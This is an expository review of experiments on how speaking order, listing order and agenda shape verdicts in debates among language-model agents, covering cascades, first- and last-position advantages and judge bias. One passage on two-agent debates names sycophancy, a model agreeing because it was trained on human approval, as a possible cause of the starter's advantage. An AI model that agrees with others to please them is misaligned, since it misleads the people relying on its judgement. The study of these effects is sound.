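# Speaking order, position bias and agenda control in simulated deliberation

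## Where order enters a simulated deliberation

A simulated deliberation is a discussion among language-model agents that ends in a collective verdict. Language models, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, are programs that take a text and write what comes next. When the question is moral, several models receive a case (such as a doctor lying to a dying patient), argue about it for a few rounds and reach a judgement. Researchers run these discussions to find out whether models reason better together than alone, and some have begun to explore using them for arbitration, dispute resolution and mental-health support.

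Whoever builds a simulated deliberation has to decide who speaks first, in what order the statements appear on the page, and which part of the case comes up first. None of these choices is a reason for or against anything the doctor did. If the participants, the case and the instructions stay the same and the verdict still changes with the order, then the order has influenced a verdict that should have depended on the arguments. Finding out how far order can change a verdict takes both experiments and mathematics.

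### The case, the agents, the rounds and the rule

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used a design with all the usual parts. The cases were posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used the 1,000 posts from early 2025 on which human commenters disagreed most. The agents were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

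An agent is a model with its standing instructions. Here the instructions explained the task and the debate format, and defined five permitted verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. Agents were to put finding the correct verdict first, and could change their minds, but not just to reach agreement. Other designs also give each agent a character to play or a moral view to represent. In every round, each agent gave a verdict and a short explanation. The debate ended when the agents agreed, and a pair that still disagreed after four rounds produced no verdict.

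*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared unanimity with six other decision rules, holding everything else fixed. Three of the seven were consensus rules, which required agreement from more than half the agents, more than 66%, or all of them. The other four were ballots, in which agents cast one vote each, ranked the answers, approved as many as they liked, or divided up to 25 points among them. The choice of rule made a large difference on some tasks. On a set of murder-mystery puzzles, groups built from a small Llama model got about 55% right using ballots other than approval voting, and 28% using consensus. Approval voting often failed to produce any decision, because the agents tended to approve everything. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) also tested a judge, a single agent that reads the proposals and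 picks one.

Speaking order interacts with the rule for ending the debate. If the debate ends when speakers agree, a second speaker who echoes the first can end it before anyone objects. A fixed number of rounds at least leaves time for an objection.

### Why every statement is an input to the next

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. In these designs, that text is the model's only record of the discussion. Before each turn, a controlling program assembles the case, the instructions and what the others have said, and the model continues from there. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) prints its template, which contains the scenario, a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), the whole discussion so far, and a request to contribute.

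In one of their transcripts, agents consider a wartime dilemma in which a parent must hand over one of two children to an enemy doctor or lose both. The first agent rates choosing a child at 2. The second refers to that score, argues that "a slightly higher score might be warranted", and gives a 3. The next four ratings are 4, 5, 5 and 5. The arguments about coercion may have justified each increase, or each agent may have gone a little beyond the number it had just read. A single transcript cannot settle which, because we don't know how the second agent would have rated the choice without seeing the first agent's response.

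Some designs show agents only the recent part of the discussion. To save space, Kaesberg and colleagues let their agents keep messages from at most two turns back. Later in the discussion, agents can no longer see an opening statement, though it can still influence them through the replies it prompted.

There is good evidence that discussion changes moral verdicts. In a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Keshmirian and colleagues gave six models standard moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. After six rounds of discussion, each agent privately rated how acceptable it was to harm one person for the greater benefit of others, so a higher rating was more utilitarian. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.4 times as great in groups as alone across all the dilemmas, and about 1.8 times as great in personal dilemmas, where someone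 inflicts the harm directly (pushing a person to their death to save five). Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those that involve flipping a switch.

The members were copies of one model, so none of them brought a new moral outlook to the group. But the group instructions asked for a consensus and the solo instructions did not, so the wording may explain some of the shift. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) partly controlled for this in *MAEBE* by telling the solo models that they, too, belonged to a group. For most models, the group's ratings still could not be predicted from the solo ratings and tended to move towards the ends of the scale.

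### Parallel, sequential and selector-run debate

In parallel, or synchronous, debate, all agents first answer at the same time, having read only the case. The program then gives each agent the others' answers, and all of them answer again at the same time. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a version that repeats this for a fixed number of rounds and decides the result by a majority vote over the last answers.

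In sequential, or round-robin, debate, agents speak one after another. *When Order Matters* (2026) explains that with three agents, the first answers alone, the second answers after reading one answer, and the third after reading two. In later rounds, each agent reads the full history up to its turn. The first round therefore produces only one independent opinion, instead of the three that the agents would give if they answered in parallel.

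Erisken and colleagues ran most of their groups this way, with six agents, four rounds and a chat that all the agents could read. They shuffled the speaking order for each of a question's twelve repetitions so that no model would always benefit from its position. This is sensible, but an average over shuffled orders does not show how far any single order would have moved the answer. Twelve repetitions also cover at most twelve of the 720 orders in which six different models can speak.

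In the third arrangement, a selector, usually another language model, decides after each contribution who speaks next. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, the documentation for a widely used tool of this kind, describes a cycle in which the selector model chooses a speaker based on the conversation so far and the participants' names and descriptions, and the program then sends that speaker's reply to everyone. By default, nobody speaks twice in a row. The speaking order therefore depends on the discussion as well as influencing it. The list of candidates given to the selector also has an order.

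In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) used this tool to restage Sidney Lumet's film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murdering his father. Each of twelve agents received a character from the film and the same file of eight pieces of evidence. In most runs, they also received the film's opening votes, with eleven jurors for guilty and Juror 8 against. The selector followed rules about rotation and a rule that guaranteed Juror 8 a chance to speak. The jurors voted every twelve turns. The trial ended when they reached a unanimous vote, or with a hung jury after three votes in a row without any change.

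Ersoz ran the trial eighteen times, three times for each combination of two models (GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout) and three conditions. Seventeen runs ended in a hung jury. In the other, Llama jurors who had received no opening votes acquitted after 64 turns and six changes of vote. GPT-4o jurors changed their votes about once per run in every condition. Llama juries went from two changes to six when Ersoz added an instruction to keep an open mind.

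Ersoz concludes that the agents stick to their first position, which fits the votes. Ersoz also suspects that GPT-4o does this more than the other model because OpenAI trained it more heavily on human feedback. That is a guess, since the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's training.

Ersoz points out that the selector, which decides who speaks next, is itself a language model and may have shaped the result. With GPT-4o and the film's opening votes, the average run lasted 44 turns, fewer than four per juror, and the selector decided who got them. Juror 12, an advertising man, is written to be sensitive to order, since he "mostly echoes the last compelling speaker". Ersoz ran no round-robin trial for comparison, so the hung juries could have come from stubborn jurors or from an unlucky sequence of speakers.

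### Four orderings

Suppose three agents consider a doctor who lied to a dying patient. One argues for utilitarianism, one argues that lying is always wrong, and one asks what a kind person would do. Four things in this deliberation have an order, and discussions of "order effects" often fail to distinguish them.

*Speaking order* is the sequence in which the agents contribute. If the utilitarian agent opens a sequential debate, the other two see its case before they write.

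*Listing order* is the order in which finished statements appear in the text an agent reads. Parallel debate has no speaking order within a round, but the program must still list the answers one after another. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses a template that lists every agent's latest complete solution, with the reading agent's own first. Ballots also have a listing order, and Kaesberg reports earlier findings that language models vote differently depending on the order of the possible answers.

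In a sequential debate, the speaking order and the listing order are usually the same, because the transcript lists statements in the order they were made. The opening statement is also at the top of the transcript, furthest from where the next agent starts writing. Reshuffling the speakers therefore changes both orders at once. To separate them, an experimenter has to collect the statements first and shuffle them afterwards.

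*The judge's reading order* matters when a model that took no part in the debate compares two options, such as "the lie was permissible" and "the lie was wrong", because one must be listed first. A swap test repeats the question with the options exchanged to show whether the choice follows their content or their position.

*The agenda* is the order of questions, rather than of speakers or statements. The group could first decide whether the doctor's words were a lie and then whether they were wrong, or it could vote on the doctor's conduct as a whole and look for the grounds later. Earlier answers can limit what the group may consistently say next, even if the agents' speaking order stays the same.

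Something similar happens on a small scale within a single model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models about dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, requesting the verdict sometimes before the explanation and sometimes after it. Reversing the order changed 22.8% of the verdicts, while simply repeating the question changed about 8% on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of order, because the reversal sample had a larger share of cases with divided blame, which are the least stable.

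When an order misleads the group on a mathematics problem, the experimenter can see it in a lower score. A moral case has no answer key, so when two orders produce different verdicts, the experimenter can't tell from the results which order misled the group, or whether both did.

### Conformity, inertia and rerun noise

How much speaking order can affect the verdicts depends on two tendencies of the agents. Conformity is the tendency to adopt verdicts that others have already given, and inertia is the tendency to repeat one's own earlier verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate the strength of both for each model from the verdicts in their debates.

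The first speaker in a sequential debate can show neither conformity nor inertia, because it has no one to follow and no earlier position to repeat. The second speaker can conform but has no position of its own to defend yet. The two tendencies can conflict only from the second round on. If agents conformed completely, they would all adopt the first speaker's verdict, so choosing the first speaker would determine the outcome. If they had complete inertia, each would keep the opinion it would have formed alone, and speaking order would have no effect. Real models fall somewhere in between, and a model that rarely changes its position in one format may readily conform in another.

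Rerun noise is the variation in verdicts when the same deliberation is run again. It arises because a model usually picks each next word at random from the likely ones, so the same text can lead to different answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured it for single models by posing each of 2,939 dilemmas three times in identical wording. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6%. A deliberation may well be noisier, because one different sentence in an opening statement changes what every later agent reads.

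Noise of this size can be mistaken for an effect of order. If a group condemns the doctor when the utilitarian speaks first and excuses the doctor when the utilitarian speaks last, the verdict might have changed even if the order had not. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, to keep costs down, so a changed verdict on any one dilemma may be due to chance. A consistent difference between two orders across 1,000 dilemmas is still good evidence that order matters.

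## The advantage of speaking first

In a sequential debate, only the first speaker answers independently, and its verdict can spread to later speakers. If the second agent adopts that verdict, the third sees two votes for it instead of one and has more reason to adopt it too. First-speaker advantage is the extra influence an agent gets from speaking first.

### How one opinion becomes a majority

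In one transcript in *When Order Matters*, three agents had to choose, from ten options, what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel onto a shaft. The correct answer was the diameter of the shaft. The first two agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which on its own answers "the thickness of the key". The third ran on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which on its own answers correctly.

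The first agent saw only the question and chose thickness. The second read that answer and also chose thickness. The third read both answers, chose thickness, and gave a reason much like theirs. All three kept this answer to the end of the fourth round. The transcript shows three agents agreeing, each with a justification, and does not contain the correct answer that one of them would have given alone.

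Two of those three agents would have chosen thickness anyway. But a single opinion can also produce a majority. Suppose the utilitarian agent speaks first about the doctor who lied to a dying patient, and calls the lie permissible. The other two agents would each have called it wrong on their own. The second is unsure and defers to the first. The third then faces two opposing verdicts and defers as well. The vote is three to nil that the lie was permissible, and from the second round on, inertia favours that verdict.

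### Information cascades

Deferring like this can be rational. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one at a time whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. Adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has one private clue, or signal, which is right with probability *p*. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not the clues behind those choices. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they toss a coin.

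Take *p* = 0.7. The first person follows their clue. The second person can infer the first clue from the first person's choice. They make the same choice if their own clue agrees with it, and toss a coin if it disagrees, because the two clues cancel out.

Suppose the third person sees two identical choices but has a clue that points the other way. That clue cancels out the first person's, leaving only the second person's choice as evidence. The second person may have tossed a coin, but their choice still favours that option, so the third person ignores their own clue and follows. Everyone later in the queue is in the same position and follows too. This is an information cascade, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines as starting once a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel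 out and the third person decides as if they were first.

The first two clues can fall in four ways.

| First clue, second clue | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 49% | Cascade on the right answer |
| Right, wrong | 21% | Coin toss: half start a right cascade, half leave the matter open |
| Wrong, right | 21% | Coin toss: half start a wrong cascade, half leave the matter open |
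| Wrong, wrong | 9% | Cascade on the wrong answer |

After two people have spoken, 59.5% of groups are in a right cascade, 19.5% are in a wrong one, and 21% are still open. The open groups start again with the same odds, so in the long run 19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or 24.7%, of groups settle on the wrong answer. The general formula is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a queue of a thousand people does only slightly better than its first member. If eleven people with equally reliable clues voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong less than 8% of the time. Even with three people, the majority is wrong more often when they choose in turn (25.8% of cases) than when they choose independently (21.6%). In the model, the first person's clue agrees with the final outcome almost 90% of the time, while the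 clue of someone far back in the queue agrees with it only about 60% of the time, although both clues are equally reliable.

Unlike the people in this queue, agents in a debate give reasons along with their verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people could see each other's clues, a long enough run of contrary evidence would eventually overturn a bad start. Debate should therefore be safer than silent imitation, provided that agents share their evidence. In the engineering example, the strong agent did not share its evidence and instead justified the answer it had adopted, which later readers could mistake for independent support. Cascades are also fragile because they rest on the clues of only a few people, so one new piece of public information can break them. A debate with several rounds gives agents more chances to supply such information.

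Language models don't weigh evidence quite as the ideal reasoners in the theoretical model do. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine language models in the position of someone who decides after others, with one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. When the clues and advisers were right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave too little weight to both. When they were right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers' decisions more than one and a half times the correct weight, and gave their own clue about four-fifths of the correct weight. But all the 55% trials were legal cases, so the legal setting, rather than the weaker evidence, could explain the difference.

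*Steering the Herd* (2025) found that its agents overreacted to private clues that contradicted what they already believed. This works against cascades, because it took a stronger consensus to make the agents ignore their own evidence. How readily a group of models conforms may therefore depend on the models and on how uncertain the question is. If disputed moral cases resemble the 55% condition, an early verdict would have the most influence in those cases.

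### What "wrong" means for a moral verdict

The cascade model assumes that a question has a correct answer, because it defines a clue as something that points to that answer more often than not. Neill, in *Cascade Effects*, considers the model clearly appropriate for laboratory games in which people guess which urn a ball came from. The moral question of whether the doctor's lie was permissible may have no correct answer. If it does have one, an agent's first reaction may be a clue to it, but nobody knows how reliable that reaction is.

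A more modest standard is to compare the group's verdict with the answers its members give alone. If two of the three agents call the lie wrong when they answer separately, and the group then calls it permissible, the group has departed from its initial majority. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a good argument should change minds, but it should do so whether it comes first or last.

Assigned roles create a further difficulty, because an agent instructed to speak for utilitarianism will give a utilitarian verdict whatever it might have said without that role. Its opening statement may contain good arguments, but its verdict is not evidence about the case. An agent that defers to that verdict as if it were a witness's testimony is treating the designer's choice of roles as evidence.

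### A direct test of speaking order

*When Order Matters* reports an experiment that changed only the speaking order and kept the models, questions and procedure fixed. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The strong agent spoke either first or after both weak agents. The researchers formed ten weak–strong pairs from seven models, and the strong model was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. The agents spoke for four rounds, and a majority vote over their final answers decided the result. The researchers kept random variation low by setting the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, to zero.

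The 798 questions came from four multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, GPQA Diamond contains very hard science questions, SuperGPQA spans 285 graduate disciplines, and AQuA-RAT consists of algebra problems. Every team debated each question in both orders.

To measure influence, the researchers recorded what each model answered alone, then kept only the questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed and the debate had ended with one of their two answers. These were about 45% of the total. The strong agent's influence is the percentage of these questions on which the group adopted its answer, and the weak side's influence is the remainder.

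| Test | Strong agent prevails: first | Strong agent prevails: last | Group accuracy: strong first | Group accuracy: strong last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.84% | 58.83% | 68.78% | 66.43% |

On average, the strong agent won 21 percentage points more of the disagreements when it spoke first. It did better going first in all forty combinations of model pair and test, but the size of the gain varied widely. When Gemini 2.5 Flash debated two copies of Flash-Lite on SuperGPQA, it won 80% of disagreements when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last. On the algebra problems with Mistral Small as the weak model, the difference was a seventh of a percentage point.

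Accuracy changed much less, by 2.3 points, and in eight of the forty combinations it was higher with the strong agent last. The two results are compatible because the strong model isn't always right and the influence figure excludes questions on which the models agreed. A 21-point shift on 45% of the questions means the winning side changed, on balance, in roughly nine debates out of a hundred, about four times the change in accuracy. Moral cases have no answer key, so the change of winner is the relevant figure for them.

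These results conflict with the suggestion by Bikhchandani and colleagues, in the original cascade paper, that it may be better for the best-informed people to decide last. If an expert goes first, everyone copies the expert and the group learns nothing more. An expert near the end can break a mistaken cascade, because experts rightly trust their own evidence over that of the people before them. In the experiment, the strong agent went last and often failed to break the mistaken cascade. The prompts didn't identify it as the stronger agent, and they instructed it to treat the others' reasoning as additional advice. Instructions to be less agreeable restored part of its influence.

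### How much of the effect comes from being first?

When the strong agent moves from first to last, it no longer speaks before the others, and it has to answer two agents that usually agree with each other because they are copies of one model. Either change may explain its drop in influence. Placing the strong agent in the middle, where it would hear only one weak agent before answering, could help to separate the two effects. Its influence there should be about as low as in last place if only speaking first matters, but somewhere between the first-place and last-place levels if the number of opposing statements matters. The researchers didn't test this because they wanted to keep the two weak agents together.

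Weak agents won 41% of the disagreements when they spoke first, about twice the 20% they won when they spoke after the strong agent. They still lost more often than they won, so speaking first did not fully make up for their lower ability.

Agents in a moral deliberation are often copies of one model with different instructions, so they may not differ in ability at all. The experiment suggests that order would then matter more. The effect of order on influence grew by almost 0.4 points for each point that the gap between the models' solo accuracy narrowed. Extending that trend to two equally able models would give an effect of about 29 points, though none of the ten pairs was that evenly matched.

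The effect of switching from multiple-choice questions to moral cases is harder to predict. On an algebra problem, a late speaker can point to an error and the others can check it, which may explain why order had the least effect on that test. Moral arguments can seldom be checked this way, so an early mistake might be harder to correct. On the other hand, models' answers may be more firmly fixed on whether to lie to a dying person than on the dimensions of machine parts, which would make them less likely to change in response to other speakers.

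An early place is not always best. *When Order Matters* also cites an experiment in which viewpoints placed later in the text had more influence. The agents had written these viewpoints independently, so an early statement had no chance to shape the later ones.

### Debates between two agents

With only two agents, no majority can form before an agent speaks, so any advantage of going first must have another source. *PRD* (2023) found early signs of such an advantage when pairs of models discussed which of two answers was better. The model that led the discussion was less likely to be persuaded to change its choice than the one that followed, and GPT-4 never changed its choice when it led.

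Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) report much larger numbers in *Beyond Inefficiency*, which mainly studies how rudeness affects debate. One agent argued for a proposition and the other against it, and in some debates one agent had instructions to be rude. Many of the propositions were moral, such as whether assisted suicide should be legal, whether animals have rights, and whether the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was justified.

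The agent that started won well over half the time with all three models.

| Model | Supporter wins when it starts | Opponent wins when it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 57.8% | 62.3% |

Because every debate has a winner and a loser, these figures also show how one side's win rate changes with the speaking order. With Llama, the agent in favour of the proposition won 69% of the debates it started and 32% of those its opponent started. With GPT-OSS the corresponding figures were 66% and 34%, and with Mistral 58% and 38%. These are averages over about sixty topics, so we can't tell from them how often changing the order would have reversed the result on a particular topic, such as assisted suicide.

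The rules of the debate may account for a little of this. *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025) describes debates in which both agents make opening statements, and the program then picks one at random to start by arguing further or conceding. The other agent then has the same choice. A debate ends when an agent writes "convinced" or when a separate moderator model finds that the two agree. The agent that replies is the first to face a new argument, and so perhaps the first to have a reason to concede. But even in the shortest condition, debates lasted about eight arguments on average. If each reply had a one-in-eight chance of being a concession, this effect would raise the starter's win rate only from 50% to about 53%.

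Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest two other causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. The other is sycophancy, a habit of agreeing that models may acquire when developers train them on human approval. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The prompts also instructed every agent to be somewhat open to persuasion, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. And the agents were trying to win for an assigned side rather than reach a joint judgement about a case.

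The advantage seems to shrink when agents form their positions independently. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), a law-making game, every agent proposes a rule for a legal dilemma and then votes on all the proposals. The first proposer's rule prevailed in 12% of runs with ten different models and 25% of runs with five copies of the same model. Both figures are close to chance, which is about 10% for ten agents and 20% for five. Group size therefore explains most of the difference, which Hota and Jokinen attribute to similar agents giving the first mover more weight.

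### Early voices in human groups

People are also influenced by whoever goes first. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts divided participants into separate "worlds" and asked them to choose among 48 unfamiliar songs. In all but one world, participants could see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds, partly because of what the first few people happened to like.

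Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. The agents read song lyrics and saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The researchers then tested whether the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success in a world of 720 agents better than the song's appeal to agents who saw no recommendations. The early choices were the better predictor for 12 of the 13 models, and for all 13 when the program also listed the songs in order of popularity. Among people, early choices were the better predictor only when the songs were listed in that order.

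In 15 of 16 human worlds, later choices also moved back towards the songs that people liked independently, but the models showed no consistent recovery. The comparison is loose because the people listened to music and the models read lyrics. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5's choices differed from its independent ones about as much as people's did. The speaking-order experiment used smaller or older models, so its 21-point result may overstate the effect for the best current ones.

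Early speakers can also influence human opinions on public questions. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Macy and colleagues in which political partisans could see earlier participants' positions. The two parties switched sides on the same policy issue from one trial to another, depending on who happened to answer early.

None of these participants talked to each other. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) studied actual discussion, comparing 500 human group chats with chats among three small language models. Both kinds of group worked on a logic puzzle in which they had to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. The models followed the majority more than the people did, settled on an answer earlier, and more often failed to mention an idea that only one member had started with. When only one member held the right answer, it usually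 prevailed only if someone repeated it early in the discussion.

Human groups, however, did no better than the models when only one member began with the right answer. They finished below that member's starting score in 53% to 79% of cases, depending on how varied the other opening answers were, compared with 46% to 51% for the models. The human range comes from fewer than a hundred groups. Tak and colleagues let members of both kinds of group speak when they wanted to instead of assigning an order, so the study provides no human figure to compare with the 21 points.

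## The advantage of being read last

Last-position advantage is the extra influence a statement has because it comes last in the text a model reads. Even in parallel debate, where no agent speaks before the others within a round, a model that reads the list of their answers may give more weight to those at the end.

### Ten finished answers in four orders

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, tested this by changing only the order in which solutions were listed. Ten copies of one model first solved a problem independently. The program then showed each copy the other solutions, followed by a request to use them as advice and give an updated answer. The last solution therefore came directly before the request.

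The researchers compared four orders. In the fixed order, each agent kept the same place throughout, and in the random order the program shuffled the places. "Truth first" put the agents with the correct answer at the top of the list, and "truth last" put them at the bottom. These two orders require an answer key, so they are useful in experiments, but a designer could not use them on an open question.

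Over 20 repetitions on logic puzzles and geometry problems, the fixed and random orders were about equally accurate, and truth last was significantly more accurate than the rest. (One sentence in the paper names truth first as the winner. This must be a slip, because the paper's results table and its other statements all favour truth last.)

Zhang and colleagues then compared truth last with the fixed order in nine models and added a set of 500 math problems. The results for five of the models show the range.

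| Model | Logic: fixed, truth last | Geometry: fixed, truth last | Mathematics: fixed, truth last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 41.2%, 64.0% | 25.2%, 48.0% | 69.6%, 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | 76.0%, 89.6% | 65.2%, 89.6% | 87.2%, 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 70.4%, 81.8% | 64.8%, 76.0% | 74.4%, 80.4% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 58.4%, 72.8% | 50.8%, 62.4% | 51.2%, 53.2% |
| Qwen-Plus | 94.0%, 94.0% | 65.2%, 69.6% | 79.8%, 80.8% |

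The largest gains were 24.4 points for the distilled DeepSeek model on geometry and 22.8 points for the smallest model on both logic and geometry. Across all nine models, the gain averaged 11 points on geometry and about 3 on mathematics.

Stronger models gained less, but they may still be sensitive to order. Order can only matter when the answers differ, and ten copies of a strong model often agree. Qwen-Plus gained only 4.4 points on geometry, although it had plenty of room to improve. Its copies may have been less affected by order, or they may have agreed on the same wrong answers, leaving no correct solution to put last.

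Sorting the answers also made the agents agree more. Final answers varied least under the truth-last order. With the smallest model on geometry, even the truth-first order produced more agreement than the fixed or random order. The way a program sorts a group's statements can therefore bring the group closer to consensus without bringing it closer to the right answer.

### Ten late answers against forty early ones

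Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much order alone can change a result. For each of three logic puzzles, they sampled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 400 times and kept 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions. They listed the 40 correct solutions first, then added incorrect ones to the end one at a time. They also did the reverse, starting with the incorrect solutions. They ran the debate round 50 times at each list length.

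| Solutions in the list, in order | Puzzle about cars | Puzzle about fruit | Puzzle about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 40 correct, 10 incorrect | 50% | 52% | 20% |
| 40 correct, 20 incorrect | 22% | 32% | 8% |
| 40 correct, 40 incorrect | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 40 incorrect, 40 correct | 94% | 100% | 78% |

*The percentages show how often the debate ended with the correct answer.*

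The last two rows have equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to the same puzzle. Swapping the two halves of the list raised average accuracy from 2% to 91%. Ten incorrect solutions at the end of the list also cancelled out 40 correct ones on two of the puzzles, and more than cancelled them out on the third.

A real deliberation is unlikely to have 80 agents, and the effect might be weaker in a short list. The researchers also tested lists that alternated correct and incorrect solutions, and some of these lists were short. With two of each and an incorrect one last, the model gave the correct answer 4%, 60% and 20% of the time on the three puzzles. The last solution seems to have strongly influenced the model on two puzzles and less so on the third. But this version of the experiment never tested an even split with a correct solution last, so the incorrect solutions may simply have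 been persuasive wherever they appeared.

The researchers chose puzzles on which the model often gave both answers. A model that nearly always gives the same answer might be harder to sway.

### When nobody knows which answer is true

The incorrect solutions gained from coming last, as the correct ones did. In a moral deliberation, the same mechanism would favour whichever view the program lists last. Suppose three agents have independently judged the doctor who lied to a dying patient. If the program always lists the utilitarian agent's statement last, the utilitarian view may gain in every case, although nobody chose to favour it. The experiments used only problems with known answers, so the size of this gain in moral cases is unknown.

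Zhang and colleagues propose a substitute for the answer key. After each round, the program counts how many agents gave each answer and lists the solutions from least to most popular. In one example, the agents must work out how many handshakes take place at a curling championship. The list has one solution with the answer 324, then two with 306, then three with 162. An agent that had first answered 306 reads the list and switches to 162, which is correct. It may have switched because 162 came last, because it was the most popular answer, or because the reasoning behind it was better.

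This method improved geometry scores by an average of 2.7 points, about a quarter of the gain from putting the truth last. Its three largest gains were between 8.8 and 9.6 points. In two of those cases, a plain vote over independent answers, without any debate, was even more accurate.

On a moral question, sorting by popularity would give the majority an advantage beyond its numbers. That is reasonable if independent agents are more likely to be right than wrong. It is harder to defend when the designer has assigned the agents their moral views, because the majority then depends on how many agents received each view.

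### Why the end of a text can count for more

Most modern language models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of small pieces called tokens. In each of the network's many layers, tokens draw information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives two opposing tendencies from this design.

The causal mask, which prevents a token from drawing on anything after it, favours the beginning of a text. Every later token can draw on the opening words, and their influence builds up from layer to layer. But many models encode the distance between tokens in a way that weakens attention to distant ones, which favours the end of the text, the part closest to where the model is writing.

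Large models make better use of the beginning and end of a long text than of the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that this contradicts an earlier theory, which implied that attention in a deep network would eventually collapse onto the first token. If the pattern also holds for lists of arguments, the middle of the list would be the worst place for a moral view.

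*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position contributes when a model predicts the next word. The preference for recent words grew steadily from layer to layer, while the slight preference for early words faded. Both patterns persisted when the researchers scrambled the words, which suggests that the patterns come from the network rather than from the text's meaning.

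These findings make a last-position advantage plausible, but they don't explain the 24-point gain. Rahimi and colleagues studied short passages and found the preference for recent positions mainly in function words such as "the" and "of". Content words leaned more towards the beginning. Nobody has yet shown how a preference among individual words leads to a preference among whole arguments.

### The closing word before a judge

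The judge of a two-sided debate reads the closing statement last and sees no reply to it. *Debatrix* (2024) found an early sign that this might matter. When GPT-4 judged competitive debates among four teams, it always chose one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the last. The researchers suspected that the last speaker seems more convincing because it can refute the others without being refuted.

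In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether speaking last helps in debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions, such as whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance won't cover if the doctor will have to pay for the supplies. Four models debated each other in pairs, with three turns per side, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. When the sides took turns, the side that spoke second won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings.

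The way the debaters got their sides may explain part of this result. The opening debater chose a side, and the closing debater had to defend the other. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge written to clash with the opener's own views. Openers often chose the side that such a judge would prefer. But the actual judge wasn't given that character and was told to be objective. If its views resembled the debaters' ordinary views, many openers had chosen the side that was harder to defend.

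Two findings give this explanation some support. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 86% of its sequential debates, which suggests that it had leanings of its own. Carro and colleagues also found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. The closing side's success may therefore come from the position of its last statement, its extra chance to reply, or having the easier case.

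Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) later avoided the problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having both sides write at the same time, so they could show the judges the same arguments in both orders. This isn't possible when the sides take turns, because a reply makes no sense if it comes before the argument it answers.

Speaking last is not always an advantage. In Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold's debates, where a debater had to persuade its opponent rather than a judge, the side that started usually won. Speaking first may help more in persuading an opponent, and speaking last in persuading an onlooker, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

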